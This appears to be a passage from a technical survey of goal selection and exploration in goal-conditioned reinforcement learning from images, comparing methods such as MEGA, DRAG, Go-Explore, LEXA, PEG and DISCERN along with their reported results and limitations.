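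To choose a goal, MEGA draws 100 past outcomes from the buffer and discards those whose estimated value suggests the agent could not reach them again. It then picks the remaining outcome with the lowest density. Each time the agent reaches this goal during an attempt, it raises its share of random actions by ten percentage points, so it explores more around the rare outcome. This added exploration substantially improved results in the maze.

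Pitis and colleagues compared several selection rules, using the same learning algorithm and drawing candidates from past outcomes in the same way for each. In one test, a point had to get from one corner of a 10 by 10 maze to the opposite corner without seeing the walls. MEGA solved the maze in about 100,000 steps (2,000 attempts of 50 steps each). The other rules, including one that spread goals evenly like Skew-Fit, failed to solve it in a million steps. In a large U-shaped maze for the ant, only MEGA and a rule that favoured goals of medium difficulty succeeded. OMEGA, a variant of MEGA that gradually switches to the test goals, also solved both mazes.

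Sampling goals evenly is slow here because most of them lie inside the area already explored. If that area is a disc with a radius of 20 steps, a rim one step wide makes up about 10% of it, and the share shrinks as the disc grows. MEGA instead concentrates on goals at the frontier.

But rare outcomes can be useless or hard to repeat. In a task where the arm had to stack two blocks, MEGA's performance began to decline after about five million steps, because the agent had started pursuing goals with blocks off the table. OMEGA remained stable, but it must be given the test goals.

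Pitis and colleagues used goals of two to six coordinates, not images, and suspect that these well-chosen coordinates were a major reason for MEGA's success. In a learned latent space, density also depends on the encoder. If retraining a VAE spread the codes for closed doors further apart, closed doors would look rarer even though nothing in the world had changed.

### Preferring goals of medium difficulty

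An agent can often produce an outcome by accident and still fail to produce it on purpose. MEGA does not track this difference. Castanet, Sigaud and Lamprier (2022), in *Stein Variational Goal Generation for adaptive Exploration in Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning*, found that MEGA discovered the valid goals efficiently, but its success in reaching them levelled off. Once all the states were familiar, nothing directed the agent back to the ones it had not mastered.

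Their method, SVGG, trains a network D(g) on recent attempts to predict the probability of reaching goal g. It then favours goals according to

$$p(g) \propto e^{f(D(g))}\;V(g)$$

where f is a smooth curve that peaks at medium difficulty. V(g) comes from a model that draws a boundary around the states visited so far, and it keeps the goals inside that boundary. SVGG maintains 100 candidate goals. At each update, they move towards places where p(g) is higher and also push one another apart, so they do not all gather around the same difficult spot.

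When the arm had to push a block through a maze, SVGG eventually reached about 80% of the test goals, while MEGA barely reached 50%. The two did about equally well in the U-shaped ant maze and at lifting a block, where walls don't divide the goal space in complicated ways. When Castanet and colleagues added walls partway through training, SVGG recovered its earlier level of success, but MEGA and Goal GAN did not. Each method had only four runs, and the goals were again coordinates.

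One of their additional tests points to a risk for image goals. They kept the moving candidates but made them seek low density, as MEGA does, and the candidates drifted into places the agent could never reach. An outcome can have low density because it is rare or because it is impossible. MEGA largely avoids confusing the two by choosing among past outcomes. An agent that searched all possible images for the lowest density would again choose pictures of static as goals.

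### Training the image model for the worst case

In *Imagine Beyond!*, Castanet and colleagues return to images with a method called DRAG. Like RIG, it samples goals from the VAE's prior, but it trains the VAE differently. If only a small part of the latent space decodes to open doors, random goals will rarely show one, so DRAG's training is meant to give rare scenes a larger share of that space.

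The method builds on distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model to do well on the worst data distribution within some distance of the actual training data. Imagine an adversary that assigns each of N training images a weight r_i, with the weights averaging 1. Let ℓ_i = −log p̂(x_i) measure how poorly the VAE models image x_i, where p̂ is the VAE's estimate of the image's probability. The adversary chooses the weights that maximise

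$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} r_i\,\ell_i \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i} r_i \log r_i$$

and the VAE then trains on the weighted images. The first term puts weight on images that the VAE models poorly, which tend to be the rare ones. The second penalises uneven weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. As λ becomes very large, all the weights approach 1 and DRAG turns into RIG.

Skew-Fit is a special case of this scheme. If the adversary can set each weight separately, the best weights follow from adding a multiplier γ for the constraint on the average and setting the derivative for each r_i to zero:

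$$\ell_i - \lambda(\log r_i + 1) - \gamma = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r_i \propto e^{\ell_i/\lambda} = \hat{p}(x_i)^{-1/\lambda}$$

This is Skew-Fit's weight with α = −1/λ. Castanet and colleagues call Skew-Fit the "non-parametric" case because each image's weight depends only on the VAE's estimate for that image, and no trained function links the weights of similar images.

They argue that this makes Skew-Fit unstable. An image of 82 by 82 pixels has 20,172 colour values, and its log-probability adds up contributions from all of them, so the log-probabilities of two pictures that look nearly the same can easily differ by several units. With λ = 1, a difference of 5 units makes one weight about 148 times the other. The weights can also jump each time the VAE is retrained, while the agent's behaviour keeps changing the data.

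DRAG therefore trains a second network, f, to set the weights. In a batch of n images, image x_i gets

$$r(x_i) = n\,\frac{e^{f(x_i)}}{\sum_{j} e^{f(x_j)}}$$

This network is trained on the adversary's objective, but its learning rate is 500 times smaller than the VAE's. Because it is a slowly changing network, it tends to give similar pictures similar weights and avoid sudden jumps. The policy also receives its codes from a slowly updated copy of the encoder, so the meaning of its inputs does not shift abruptly.

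The main loop has four steps:

1. The agent pursues goals drawn from the VAE's prior and stores the images it sees.
2. The weighting network trains on a sample of stored images and learns to give more weight to those that the VAE models poorly.
3. The VAE trains on the same sample with these weights.
4. The policy trains on the stored steps.

### Four mazes and a walled-in arm

Castanet and colleagues compared DRAG with RIG and Skew-Fit in five environments. In four of them, the agent was a dot in a maze seen from above. It started in the bottom left corner and had 50 steps per attempt, and the furthest area was at least 40 steps away. In the fifth, a robot arm started between four brick walls and had to move around them. The researchers ran each method six times in every environment, for four million steps per run, and measured success coverage, the share of test goals the agent reached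 on request.

In one maze, RIG never got properly past the first U-turn, and samples from its VAE's prior decoded almost entirely to positions before that turn. Skew-Fit often got past such bottlenecks, but its results varied greatly between runs. DRAG was more consistent and reached an average coverage of about 80%.

More accurate density estimates do not seem to explain the advantage. When Castanet and colleagues based each estimate on ten latent samples instead of one, neither Skew-Fit nor DRAG improved. This fits their explanation that smoother weights produce the advantage.

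They tuned the methods fairly, trying seven values of α for Skew-Fit and using the best, −1, and tuning the settings shared by all the methods to suit RIG. But the full Skew-Fit method might have done better. Their version only reweighted the VAE's training images and drew its goals from the prior, whereas Pong and colleagues drew goals directly from reweighted stored images in most of their image tasks.

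*Imagine Beyond!* is also inconsistent about λ, which matters to anyone repeating the experiment. Its list of settings gives 0.01, but in its test of different values, the best results came with λ between 10 and 100.

### Adding a selection rule to DRAG

A second experiment tested whether DRAG benefits from choosing its goals more carefully. The agent drew a set of candidates from the VAE's prior and applied one of four rules:

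- MEGA's rule took the candidate whose code had the lowest density among the codes of visited images.
- The rule from Latent Go-Explore, another method that seeks out rare states, ranked the candidates by density and usually took one of the rarest.
- Goal GAN's rule chose at random among candidates with a predicted success rate between 30% and 70%.
- SVGG's rule smoothly favoured candidates with a predicted success rate near 50%.

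The two rules that favoured rare goals did not improve on DRAG alone. Goal GAN's rule made DRAG worse, and SVGG's made it significantly better.

The last two rules both favour medium difficulty, but they treat hard goals differently. Goal GAN's rule never selects a goal with a predicted success rate of 10%. In SVGG's rule, f is the curve 6D(1 − D), which is 1.5 at a success rate of 50% and 0 at a success rate of zero. The agent is therefore only e^1.5, or about 4.5, times as likely to choose a goal with a 50% success rate as an equally available one that it expects always to fail at. Castanet and colleagues think that excluding hard goals stopped the agent from exploring. Their 30–70% band was narrower than the 10–90% band in Florensa and colleagues' original experiments, so a wider one might have done less harm.

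With an ordinary VAE, as in RIG, the order was reversed, and the two rules that favoured rare goals did better than SVGG's. RIG did best with the rule from Latent Go-Explore, but it still averaged less than 60% coverage, well below DRAG without any rule. Preferring goals of medium difficulty does little for an agent whose image model covers only the area around its starting point, because the medium-difficulty goals are also in that area.

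### Where diversity should enter

Castanet and colleagues conclude that if the VAE's training already accounts for rare states, goal selection no longer has to encourage exploration and can focus on improving control. Their results support this for agents that draw goals from a VAE's prior. A selection rule can only choose among the candidates it receives, so if the VAE generates no images of open doors, the agent can't select one as a goal, whether the rule favors rare goals or goals of medium difficulty.

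An archive of past outcomes offers a way around this limit. Once a robot has opened the door by accident, it can use its picture of the open door as a goal, even if the VAE would rarely generate one. The original MEGA chooses goals this way, and so does Skew-Fit in most of its image tasks. But Castanet and colleagues applied MEGA's rule only to samples from the prior, so their finding that it adds nothing to DRAG may not hold for candidates from an archive.

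Reweighting the VAE's training could still help an agent that chooses its goals from an archive. If the VAE was trained on so few images of open doors that it gives open and closed doors nearly the same code, an agent rewarded for latent distance can earn the reward for an open-door goal without touching the door. Combining archive goals with an ordinary VAE in the same mazes would show how much of DRAG's advantage comes from better goals rather than better codes.

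Methods can also add diversity while training the policy. *ViSA* (2026) trains a goal-conditioned agent on the states it has visited plus others that it rarely reaches. This expanded the range of states in the training data and improved performance. However, when the extra states were random ones from the replay buffer, the agent did worse than with no extra states. *ViSA* attributes this to the random states' weak connection to those the agent was visiting at the time.

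An even spread of goals may not be the best target either. *Variational Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Unsupervised Discovery of Skills* (2023) proposes choosing goals for which the agent's value estimates are uncertain. It argues that this raises the entropy of visited states at least as fast as the even spread that Skew-Fit aims for. The argument assumes that the agent has an accurate policy and model of its environment, and that uncertainty tends to be higher in states visited less often. The last assumption is plausible, since uncertainty starts high in new states and fades with enough samples. But an agent again lacks an accurate policy at the start.

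Some recent agents still take their practice goals from recent experience. In *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent keeps a pool of 512 recently visited states and picks as practice goals those whose learned codes best match a final goal. The final goal gives the search a direction, which the cabinet robot lacked, but the policy still determines which states enter the pool and what data is used to learn the codes.

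## How can an agent find goals beyond anything it has seen?

When an agent chooses a stored picture as its goal and succeeds, its camera shows something it has already seen. New outcomes come only from noise in its actions and from failed attempts that happen to end somewhere unfamiliar. Mendonca, Rybkin and colleagues (2021) argue in *Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models* that goals from a VAE trained on the same pictures also stay within or near the edge of the agent's experience.

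Suppose a kitchen robot has often pushed the kettle but never opened the cabinet. It has no stored picture of an open cabinet, so it cannot choose one as a goal. It could return to situations it has rarely seen and try actions there. Or it could use a world model, a learned network that predicts the results of actions, to find actions that might lead to something unfamiliar.

### Returning before exploring

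Many agents explore by mixing random actions into everything they do, which makes distant places hard to revisit. For example, an agent that takes a wrong action 5% of the time, at random, will complete a 100-action route in only 0.6% of its attempts if any wrong action spoils the route. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) call this problem derailment in *First return, then explore*. They also describe detachment, where an algorithm loses track of a promising place and never goes back.

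Their algorithm, Go-Explore, keeps an archive and repeats four steps:

1. It picks a stored state, with a preference for promising ones.
2. It returns to that state without exploring on the way.
3. It explores from there, for example with random actions.
4. It adds any new kinds of state to the archive, together with the actions that led to them.

AGME, the archive search described earlier, varies a whole movement and reruns it, while Go-Explore keeps the stored route and adds new actions at the end.

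To decide whether a state is new, Go-Explore shrinks the camera image and reduces the number of shades. Images that look the same afterwards belong to the same cell, and the archive keeps one entry per cell. If the agent finds a shorter or higher-scoring route to a known cell, it replaces the old route. One version uses images of 8 by 11 pixels with 8 grey levels. That still allows about 3 × 10^79 cells, but the agent stores only those it has visited.

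If the frames are shrunk too little, almost every frame becomes its own cell, but if they are shrunk too much, different situations share a cell and the agent stops exploring. Ecoffet and colleagues' agent therefore adjusts the shrinking at regular intervals, using a sample of recent frames. Small but important details can still disappear. Gallouédec and Dellandréa (2022), in *Cell-Free Latent Go-Explore*, note that in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, exploration increases by several orders of magnitude if the cells record whether the player has a key.

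In their main game experiments, Ecoffet and colleagues returned to stored states by restoring a saved copy of the simulator, then trained a policy on the best routes. With cells made from shrunken images, the policy averaged 43,791 points on Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 11,618 for the best earlier algorithm and 4,753 for an average human. An earlier paper, *Go-Explore* (2019), reports that the number of cells in this game was still rising linearly after 1.2 billion frames. The search was still finding new images, although a new cell may not be useful.

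Go-Explore was also tested on a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on one of four shelves, two of them behind latched doors. For this task, designers chose what the cells recorded. Go-Explore found ways to reach all four shelves. A method that used the same cell definition but rewarded the robot for visiting rare cells found only a fraction as many cells, even with 50 times as many frames. However, part of Go-Explore's lead may come from its ability to jump to saved states, which a real robot can't do.

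### Latent Go-Explore

Gallouédec and Dellandréa replace the cells with a learned latent space and the saved states with a goal-conditioned policy. Their algorithm, Latent Go-Explore, estimates how densely past observations fill each part of the latent space and ranks them from rarest to most common. It chooses the observation with rank R as its goal with probability

$$P(R) = p\,(1-p)^{R-1}$$

With p = 0.1, for example, it picks the rarest observation 10% of the time and one of the ten rarest 65% of the time. Errors in the density values affect the choice only if they change the ranking.

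A distant goal is hard to reach directly, so the agent follows subgoals from the attempt that first led there, skipping any that are too close to the previous one in latent space. When it arrives, it repeats its previous action 90% of the time and otherwise picks one at random. This keeps it moving in one direction for about ten steps on average instead of jittering in place.

In a maze, Latent Go-Explore covered almost all the reachable space within 100,000 steps. The original Go-Explore also beat random actions, but Skew-Fit, which favours rare goals, was not significantly better than them. When Gallouédec and Dellandréa ended each attempt as soon as the agent reached its goal, coverage fell sharply. The agent still went to the edge of what it knew, but had little chance to go further.

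Latent Go-Explore observed coordinates in the maze and the positions of the gripper and an object in a robot task. It used images only in the two video games, where it found slightly more cells than the version of Go-Explore without saved states, but each method had just three runs. Both found far fewer cells than Go-Explore with saved states and hand-chosen cells.

Like AGME, the method also needs every attempt to start in the same situation.

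### Learning where the frontier is

A rare image may be close to the start, and the agent may not be able to reach a distant one reliably. *LEAF* (Bharadhwaj, Garg and Shkurti, 2020) measures the frontier in time steps instead. Its agent encodes images with a VAE and trains a reachability network that takes two latent states and a number k. The network outputs 1 if the agent can get from the first state to the second within k steps, and 0 otherwise.

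The training examples come from the agent's own attempts. A pair of states is a positive example if they occurred fewer than k steps apart, and a negative example if they occurred more than 1.3k steps apart. The gap between the two limits makes the classes easier to separate.

Before each attempt, the agent draws random states from the VAE and asks the network which of them it can reach for each k. The frontier consists of the furthest states that it can reach reliably. (The published formula takes the largest k for which at least 80% of the sampled states are reachable. Taken literally, this fails: a state within reach in 20 steps is also within reach in 21, so the largest k would normally be the whole episode, leaving no time to explore.)

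The agent also has a goal beyond the frontier. It first goes to the frontier state closest to that goal in latent space, without adding noise to its actions. It then adds noise as it continues towards the goal. Episodes get longer during training, so the agent has time to go further as its skills improve.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues explain the benefit with a simple calculation. On a flat plane, t random steps of length 1 take an agent a typical distance of √t from where it began. An agent that moves at random for 100 steps therefore ends up about 10 units away. If it instead walks straight to a frontier 50 units away and spends the other 50 steps moving at random, they put its distance at up to

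$$50 + \sqrt{50} \approx 57$$

This overstates the average distance, because the random steps may also lead sideways or back. The typical distance is √(50² + 50), or about 50.5. The agent still gets five times as far as with random steps alone, if it can reach the frontier.

In simulations with camera images, LEAF did about as well as Skew-Fit at pushing a puck, and significantly better when the arm had to push the puck to one place and then move its hand to another. Each method had three runs. With a real robot arm, LEAF also learned to put a peg in a hole, but the agent received positions and velocities instead of images, and its reward was based on the known distance to the hole.

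### Collecting goals on random walks

In *Walk the Random Walk*, Mezghani, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2022) take future goals directly from the agent's exploratory steps. The agent goes towards a goal from its memory and then takes a fixed number of random steps. Only observations from these random steps can enter the memory, because they are more likely to show something new than observations from the route the agent has practised.

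A reachability network compares each candidate with every item in memory, and the agent adds the candidate only if it is far enough from all of them. This keeps the memory from filling up with near-duplicates. The network learns from the random walks to predict whether two observations come from the same walk and lie within a set number of steps of each other. Because the policy doesn't generate this data, the measure of closeness depends less on what the policy has learned so far.

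On a pushing task where the agent received coordinates, the puck ended up 2.1 cm from its target on average with this filter and 6.0 cm without it. With images, the distance was 4.1 cm, slightly better than Skew-Fit's 4.9 cm. When Mezghani and colleagues replaced the network with the true distance on the coordinate task, the agent did about equally well, so they suspect the network works less well on images.

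Random steps are also a weak way to explore. A robot taking them may move a puck a little further, but it will rarely grasp a handle, turn it and pull. It would have to do this by accident at least once to get an open cabinet into its memory.

### Exploring inside a world model

LEXA (Latent Explorer Achiever), by Mendonca and colleagues, learns a world model from camera images and uses the model's predictions to train two policies. The explorer learns to choose actions that lead to unfamiliar situations, and the achiever learns to reach the situations shown in the images that the explorer finds.

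The world model turns each image into a short code and combines it with a memory of what happened before. From this state and an action, it predicts the next state, so the agent can try out long sequences of actions without moving the robot or generating every image along the way.

To find unfamiliar situations, LEXA trains several small networks, each of which predicts the next state from the current one. They start with different random weights. Where the agent has plenty of data, they learn to make similar predictions, and elsewhere they tend to differ. The explorer's reward is their disagreement:

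$$r^e(s_t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathrm{Var}_k\big[f(s_t,\theta_k)\big]_n$$

Here f(s_t, θ_k) is network k's prediction, and the formula averages the variance between networks over the N dimensions of the prediction. If three networks predict a single number as 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51, the variance is close to zero. If they predict 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, it is about 0.11, so the explorer prefers the second situation.

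Rewarding disagreement among networks works better with a flickering screen than the surprise score in TAXONS, which would stay high. Once the networks have trained on enough pictures of the screen, they should eventually all predict the same average, so the reward fades.

Training repeats these steps:

1. The world model trains on everything the agent has recorded.
2. The explorer practises in the model and learns to maximise disagreement over many future steps.
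3. The achiever draws goal images from the replay buffer and practises reaching them in the model.
4. The explorer and the achiever take turns acting in the real environment, and the agent records what the camera shows.

LEXA's explorer chooses a sequence of actions that seems worth trying, without a goal image. Once the robot has carried out the actions, the camera records an achievable image, which the achiever can use as a goal. LEXA therefore never has to generate an image of something it hasn't seen.

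### Measuring distance in steps

The achiever also needs a reward, which one version of LEXA computes as the cosine similarity between the latent state and the goal. This works well when the robot's body fills the image. In a kitchen, however, the agent can earn most of the reward by putting its arm in the right place without moving the kettle.

The other version estimates how many steps separate two images. A network d trains on pairs from the achiever's imagined attempts and learns to predict

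$$d(\hat e_t,\hat e_{t+k}) \approx \frac{k}{H}$$

where ê_t is the predicted code of the image at step t and H is the length of the imagined attempt. The reward is −d. Moving an arm across the scene takes few steps, but moving a kettle takes many, so the kettle now counts for more. Since pairs from one attempt are never far apart, a tenth of the training pairs combine images from different attempts, with the distance set to its maximum. Without these pairs, the agent learned more slowly.

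Mendonca and colleagues tested LEXA on goal images from four simulated environments. In two, a two-legged walker or a four-legged robot had to adopt various poses. In the others, a robot arm moved blocks between bins or handled objects in a kitchen. The agents did not see the test goals during training. The table gives the percentage of goals reached, averaged over each environment. DDL is an earlier method that also learns distances in time steps but has no separate explorer.

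| Environment | LEXA, distance in steps | LEXA, cosine | DDL | Skew-Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 37.5 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Blocks and bins | 69.4 | 45.8 | 35.4 | 15.8 |
| Four-legged robot | 31.4 | 56.1 | 22.5 | 5.5 |
| Walker | 36.7 | 73.1 | 40.0 | 0.0 |

The averages hide large differences between tasks. In the kitchen, at its best point in training, LEXA with distance in steps opened the sliding cabinet in every trial and moved the kettle correctly in 83%. It succeeded with the hinged cabinet in 39% of trials and with the light switch in 28%. It never succeeded with the microwave, the burner, or the sliding cabinet and light switch together. With the blocks, it pushed both forward in 94% of trials but placed both correctly in only 44%.

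These results don't show how much of the improvement came from the explorer, because Skew-Fit ran in its original form and lacked both a world model and LEXA's explorer. A better test ran LEXA without its explorer. In the environment with blocks, the agent then failed to discover the more interesting tasks. But the explorer alone was not enough, since two other goal-reaching methods used it and still solved none of the kitchen tasks.

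On Skew-Fit's own pushing task, LEXA brought the puck to within 2.3 cm of its target on average, about half of Skew-Fit's distance.

### Choosing a goal for what happens next

LEXA's achiever draws its practice goals at random from the replay buffer, so many of its real attempts lead to familiar places. *Planning Goals for Exploration* (Hu, Chang and colleagues, 2023) introduced PEG (Planning Exploratory Goals) to make better use of these attempts. PEG treats a goal as a command to the policy and predicts where the policy would end up if given that command.

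Each attempt has two halves. The goal-conditioned policy π^G first pursues a goal g and ends in some state s_T. An explorer trained on disagreement, like LEXA's, then takes over. PEG chooses the goal that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{s_T \sim \pi^G(g)}\big[V^E(s_T)\big]$$

where V^E(s_T) is the total reward that the explorer can expect if it starts from s_T. A rare state at the end of a blind alley may have a low value, because it leads nowhere new.

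To find such a goal, PEG draws random candidates from the whole state space and simulates the policy's response to each in the world model. It then averages the candidates, giving more weight to those with a high value:

$$\mu = \frac{\sum_k e^{\gamma V_k}\,g_k}{\sum_k e^{\gamma V_k}}$$

V_k is the value of candidate g_k, and γ sets how heavily the average weights the highest-value candidates. PEG draws new candidates around this average and repeats the process several times.

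The chosen goal doesn't have to be achievable. In a maze for a simulated ant, PEG sometimes chose points inside a wall because the model predicted that the ant would end up somewhere useful while trying to reach them. Péré and colleagues found that random goals outside the reachable area can also help a robot arm explore. PEG instead looks for the goals that help most.

Halfway through training, the ant had recorded about 68,000 states in the furthest part of the maze with PEG, compared with about 3,000 with MEGA, which pursues the rarest past outcome. When a robot arm had to stack three blocks, PEG succeeded in about 30% of trials, while all the other methods stayed close to zero. Each method had ten runs and used the same world-model agent, so these comparisons isolate the effect of goal choice better than LEXA's comparison with Skew-Fit does.

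The advantage came partly from goals outside past experience. The ant did worse when Hu and colleagues scored goals the same way but allowed only those in the replay buffer. It never reached the test goals when they removed the explorer from the second half of each attempt.

In PEG's tests, the agents' observations and goals were true states of 2 to 29 numbers, not images. Using PEG directly on pixels would fail, since random candidates would be visual noise and averaging two pictures of a disc in different places would produce two faint discs. Hu and colleagues suggest searching a compact latent space instead, which they have not tried but expect to need only small changes to their code. This might work even if some latent goals decode to impossible scenes, because PEG only needs different commands to produce different behaviour.

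### Frontier subgoals and exploratory models since 2025

*Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Sotirchos, Ajanović and Kober, 2026) presents SIERL, which explores the frontier more cautiously than MEGA. It avoids very familiar subgoals, but among the rest it favours those the agent has already practised a little, so that the agent masters one part of the frontier before moving on.

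SIERL measures how familiar a route is by multiplying together N/(N + 1) for every state on it, where N is the number of visits to that state. A route through ten states with nine visits each scores 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35. With 99 visits each, it scores 0.90. A longer route therefore needs more visits to each state before it counts as familiar. SIERL then favours subgoals that are easy to reach and close to a final goal, which the designer supplies.

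In small grid worlds, SIERL learned to reach randomly chosen places as well as the final goal. In the two larger worlds, it clearly beat all the other methods on random goals, but in one of them an agent rewarded for novelty did better at reaching the final goal. When Sotirchos and colleagues stopped filtering out familiar subgoals, success on random goals rose, but the agent learned the final goal less consistently. Like DisCo and its relatives, SIERL depends on visit counts, so to work with camera images it would first need a way to group similar ones.

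*Language and Experience* (2025) describes an agent that learns the rules of games and can set itself goals it has never achieved. Its possible goals are collisions it could cause between objects, for instance by pushing one into another. It keeps 20 candidate models of the game and gives a collision a higher exploration value if the models predict different outcomes. It chooses a goal by combining this value with how much it expects the collision to help it win. The agent doesn't need a picture of the result, but it does need a list of the objects in the game, which an image doesn't provide.

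### When the world model is wrong

A world model, like a VAE, trains on the agent's past, so its predictions are least reliable in the unfamiliar places an explorer is trying to reach. Many of these errors do little harm. If a promising action does nothing, the robot has wasted one attempt, and the model can learn from the result. In PEG's ant maze, the impossible goals in the middle wall disappeared as the policy and the model improved.

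False agreement is more of a problem. The networks in an ensemble learn from the same data and usually have the same design. If all the furniture the robot has touched stayed still, the networks may all predict that the cabinet door will too. The explorer then has no reason to pull the handle. Different starting weights make this less likely but can't rule it out.

Model errors also matter more for the achiever, because it learns mostly from imagined attempts. If the model wrongly predicts that a kettle moves whenever the hand comes close, the achiever may learn to move the hand near the kettle without touching it. Mendonca and colleagues therefore let the achiever practise in the real environment, where such mistakes show up in the data.

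Long predictions are riskier than short ones. To choose a goal for the block-stacking arm, PEG has to predict 75 steps ahead. If each step increased the existing error by 5%, the error would be about 39 times as large by the end. Hu and colleagues say this reliance on long predictions may be a weakness.

Feng, Ost and colleagues (2026), in *EpicWorldModel*, show how a model can be confidently wrong when a robot has to find a fridge outside its view. A model that predicts only one future may place the fridge where it stood in the training data, even if this kitchen has a different layout. Their model instead generates ten possible futures for each sequence of actions. The robot prefers actions that bring these futures close to the goal image, but also gets a bonus, weighted by β, for actions whose futures vary widely.

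In a simulated kitchen, a model that predicted one future succeeded in 45% of 60 trials. Predicting several futures raised this to 72%, and adding the bonus raised it to 80%. The bonus helped most when less than half of the goal was visible at the start, raising success from one of six trials to five. When the goal was almost fully visible, the bonus slightly reduced success, from 21 of 22 trials to 19. These groups are small, particularly the first.

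Feng and colleagues give the robot its goal image and train the kitchen model on 500 human demonstrations, so the robot searches for a known goal rather than discovering new ones. Their measure of uncertainty also differs from LEXA's. The ten futures come from a single network and vary when the training data are consistent with several outcomes. A flickering screen would therefore keep the bonus high no matter how much data the model had. In a kind of room missing from the data, all ten futures could show the fridge in the same wrong place.

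## How can the agent tell what it controls and what is within its reach?

Suppose a robot works at a table by a window. It picks as its goal a stored picture that shows the kettle on the left and a cloud in the window. The robot can move the kettle, but it can't bring back the cloud. If success requires an exact match, the robot will fail however well it handles the kettle, even though the picture came from its own camera.

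A television that shows random pictures is a particular problem for agents that seek novelty. Almost every picture on the screen is new, so an agent that favours rare outcomes keeps choosing these pictures as goals. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem.

The robot therefore needs a measure of success that excludes what it can't control, and a way to recognise goals that aren't worth pursuing, at least for now.

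### Why distance is a poor measure of success

In the video game Seaquest, the player steers a submarine among fish. Suppose the submarine and three fish each cover the same number of pixels, and none of them is where the goal image shows it. All four then contribute equally to the squared pixel distance. Moving any one of them into place removes a quarter of that distance, so the agent gets the same reward for steering the submarine into place as it gets when a fish happens to swim into place.

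The distance between VAE codes has a similar weakness, because the VAE has to rebuild both the fish and the submarine and so stores both. Latent distance can fail even without distractors. In *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Models*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that sees two rooms joined by a doorway and has to reach the place shown in a goal image. A planner uses a world model to predict where different action sequences lead, then picks the sequence whose predicted end state has a code closest to that of the goal image.

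This planner succeeded in only 1.7% of trials, although the codes contained the agent's position almost perfectly. When Li and colleagues extracted the position from the same codes and measured distance by position alone, success rose to 94.2%. The directions in latent space that carry position account for only 0.5–0.7% of the squared distance between codes, so that distance mostly reflects other differences. A much longer search for good actions raised success only to 2.5%, because the planner was still trying to minimize the distance between full codes.

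### Picking the goal out of a line-up

In *Unsupervised Control through Non-Parametric Discriminative Rewards* (Warde-Farley, Van de Wiele and colleagues, 2018), an agent called DISCERN learns its reward. It draws its goals at random from a buffer of 1,024 past images. After each attempt, a second network receives the final image and must identify the goal in a set that also contains K decoy images from the buffer.

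The network turns each image into a short code. Let ℓ_x be the cosine similarity between the codes of the final image s_T and another image x. It is 1 if the codes point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The network gives the true goal g the probability

$$\hat q(g\,|\,s_T) = \frac{e^{\beta \ell_g}}{e^{\beta \ell_g} + \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{\beta \ell_{d_k}}}$$

where d₁ to d_K are the decoys and β sets how sharply the network distinguishes between similarities. DISCERN uses four decoys and β = 5. If the final image has a similarity of 1 to the goal and 0 to every decoy, the goal gets a probability of 97%. If all five similarities are equal, it gets 20%. Training adjusts the codes to raise this probability, and the policy trains on the reward max(0, ℓ_g).

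This favours features that the agent controls. In Seaquest, once the policy has begun to steer towards its goals, the submarine's position at the end of an attempt helps identify which picture was the goal. The positions of the fish don't help, because the fish have moved on by then. The codes therefore come to depend more on the submarine than on the fish.

An untrained policy doesn't steer towards anything, so at first the final image gives no clue to the goal. Hindsight relabelling helps by replacing the goal, in a quarter of cases, with one of the last three images of the attempt and setting the reward to 1. Without relabelling, the DISCERN agent reached only 11.4% of its test goals in Seaquest and 8% in Montezuma's Revenge. With relabelling but no learned reward, it reached 12% and 11.4%, about as many as by acting at random. Relabelling probably also works slightly against the purpose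 of the line-up, since fish barely move in three frames and their positions therefore help to identify a relabelled goal.

### What DISCERN learned to control

Warde-Farley and colleagues compared DISCERN with agents that used the same policy network and relabelling but one of three other rewards. The first was based on pixel distance and the second on an autoencoder's codes. The third came from a discriminator, a network trained to distinguish pairs of identical goal images from pairs made up of a goal image and a final image.

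In both Atari games, an attempt succeeded if the player's character ended close to its goal position, within 10% of the playable area's width horizontally and 10% of its height vertically. DISCERN reached a large share of the goals, and in Seaquest it matched the submarine's position while ignoring the fish. None of the other agents learned to reach goals reliably in either game. One of them also learned its reward, using a discriminator, so learning the reward is not enough by itself.

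The results were more mixed on the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated physical tasks. Each agent received camera images and had 20 tries at each of 100 goals per task. DISCERN did better than the others on several tasks but not all, and every agent failed at almost all the goals in a task where a robot arm handles a ball. When the task was to balance a pole on a cart, DISCERN always matched the cart's position but ignored the pole. The agent with the autoencoder matched both if the pole hung down, and neither if it pointed up.

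The agent can influence the pole, so the pole isn't a distractor. But if the cart's position is enough to distinguish the goal from four random decoys, the agent can do well without learning to control the pole. Decoys with the cart in the same place as in the goal image would remove this shortcut, but Warde-Farley and colleagues did not test them.

In DeepMind Lab, where the agent moves through a 3D world in first person, DISCERN learned to put the wall and the horizon at about the right place in the image, but not to go to where the goal image was taken.

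### The missing half of the objective

DISCERN and Skew-Fit start from the same objective, which rewards diverse goals and reliable control. The line-up encourages reliable control. Warde-Farley and colleagues drop the term for diverse goals, the entropy H(G), because the buffer determines it and it doesn't depend directly on either network's parameters. But the policy still affects the entropy over time, because its behaviour determines what enters the buffer.

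If a robot's buffer contained only pictures of a closed cabinet door, all the codes would be nearly identical, and it would be impossible to pick the goal out from the decoys. The robot would still get almost the full reward for leaving the door closed, because max(0, ℓ_g) does not depend on the decoys.

DISCERN has an optional rule for making the images in its buffer more varied. It compares a new image with a randomly chosen one from the buffer, and normally replaces the old image only if the new one is further from the rest in pixel distance. This greatly increased the variety of states in the buffer, especially early in training. But because the rule uses pixel distance, it would also favour unusual pictures on a television.

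### Measuring distance by time

Other learned measures, such as those in LEXA and LEAF, use the number of steps between two situations. Li and colleagues repaired their two-room planner by training a small network to predict how many steps apart pairs of images occurred in recorded trajectories. The planner then minimised the predicted number of steps to the goal. Success rose from 7.0% to 96.7% in their main test, and from 32.7% to 84.0% with a different world model. When they shuffled the step counts during training, success fell to zero.

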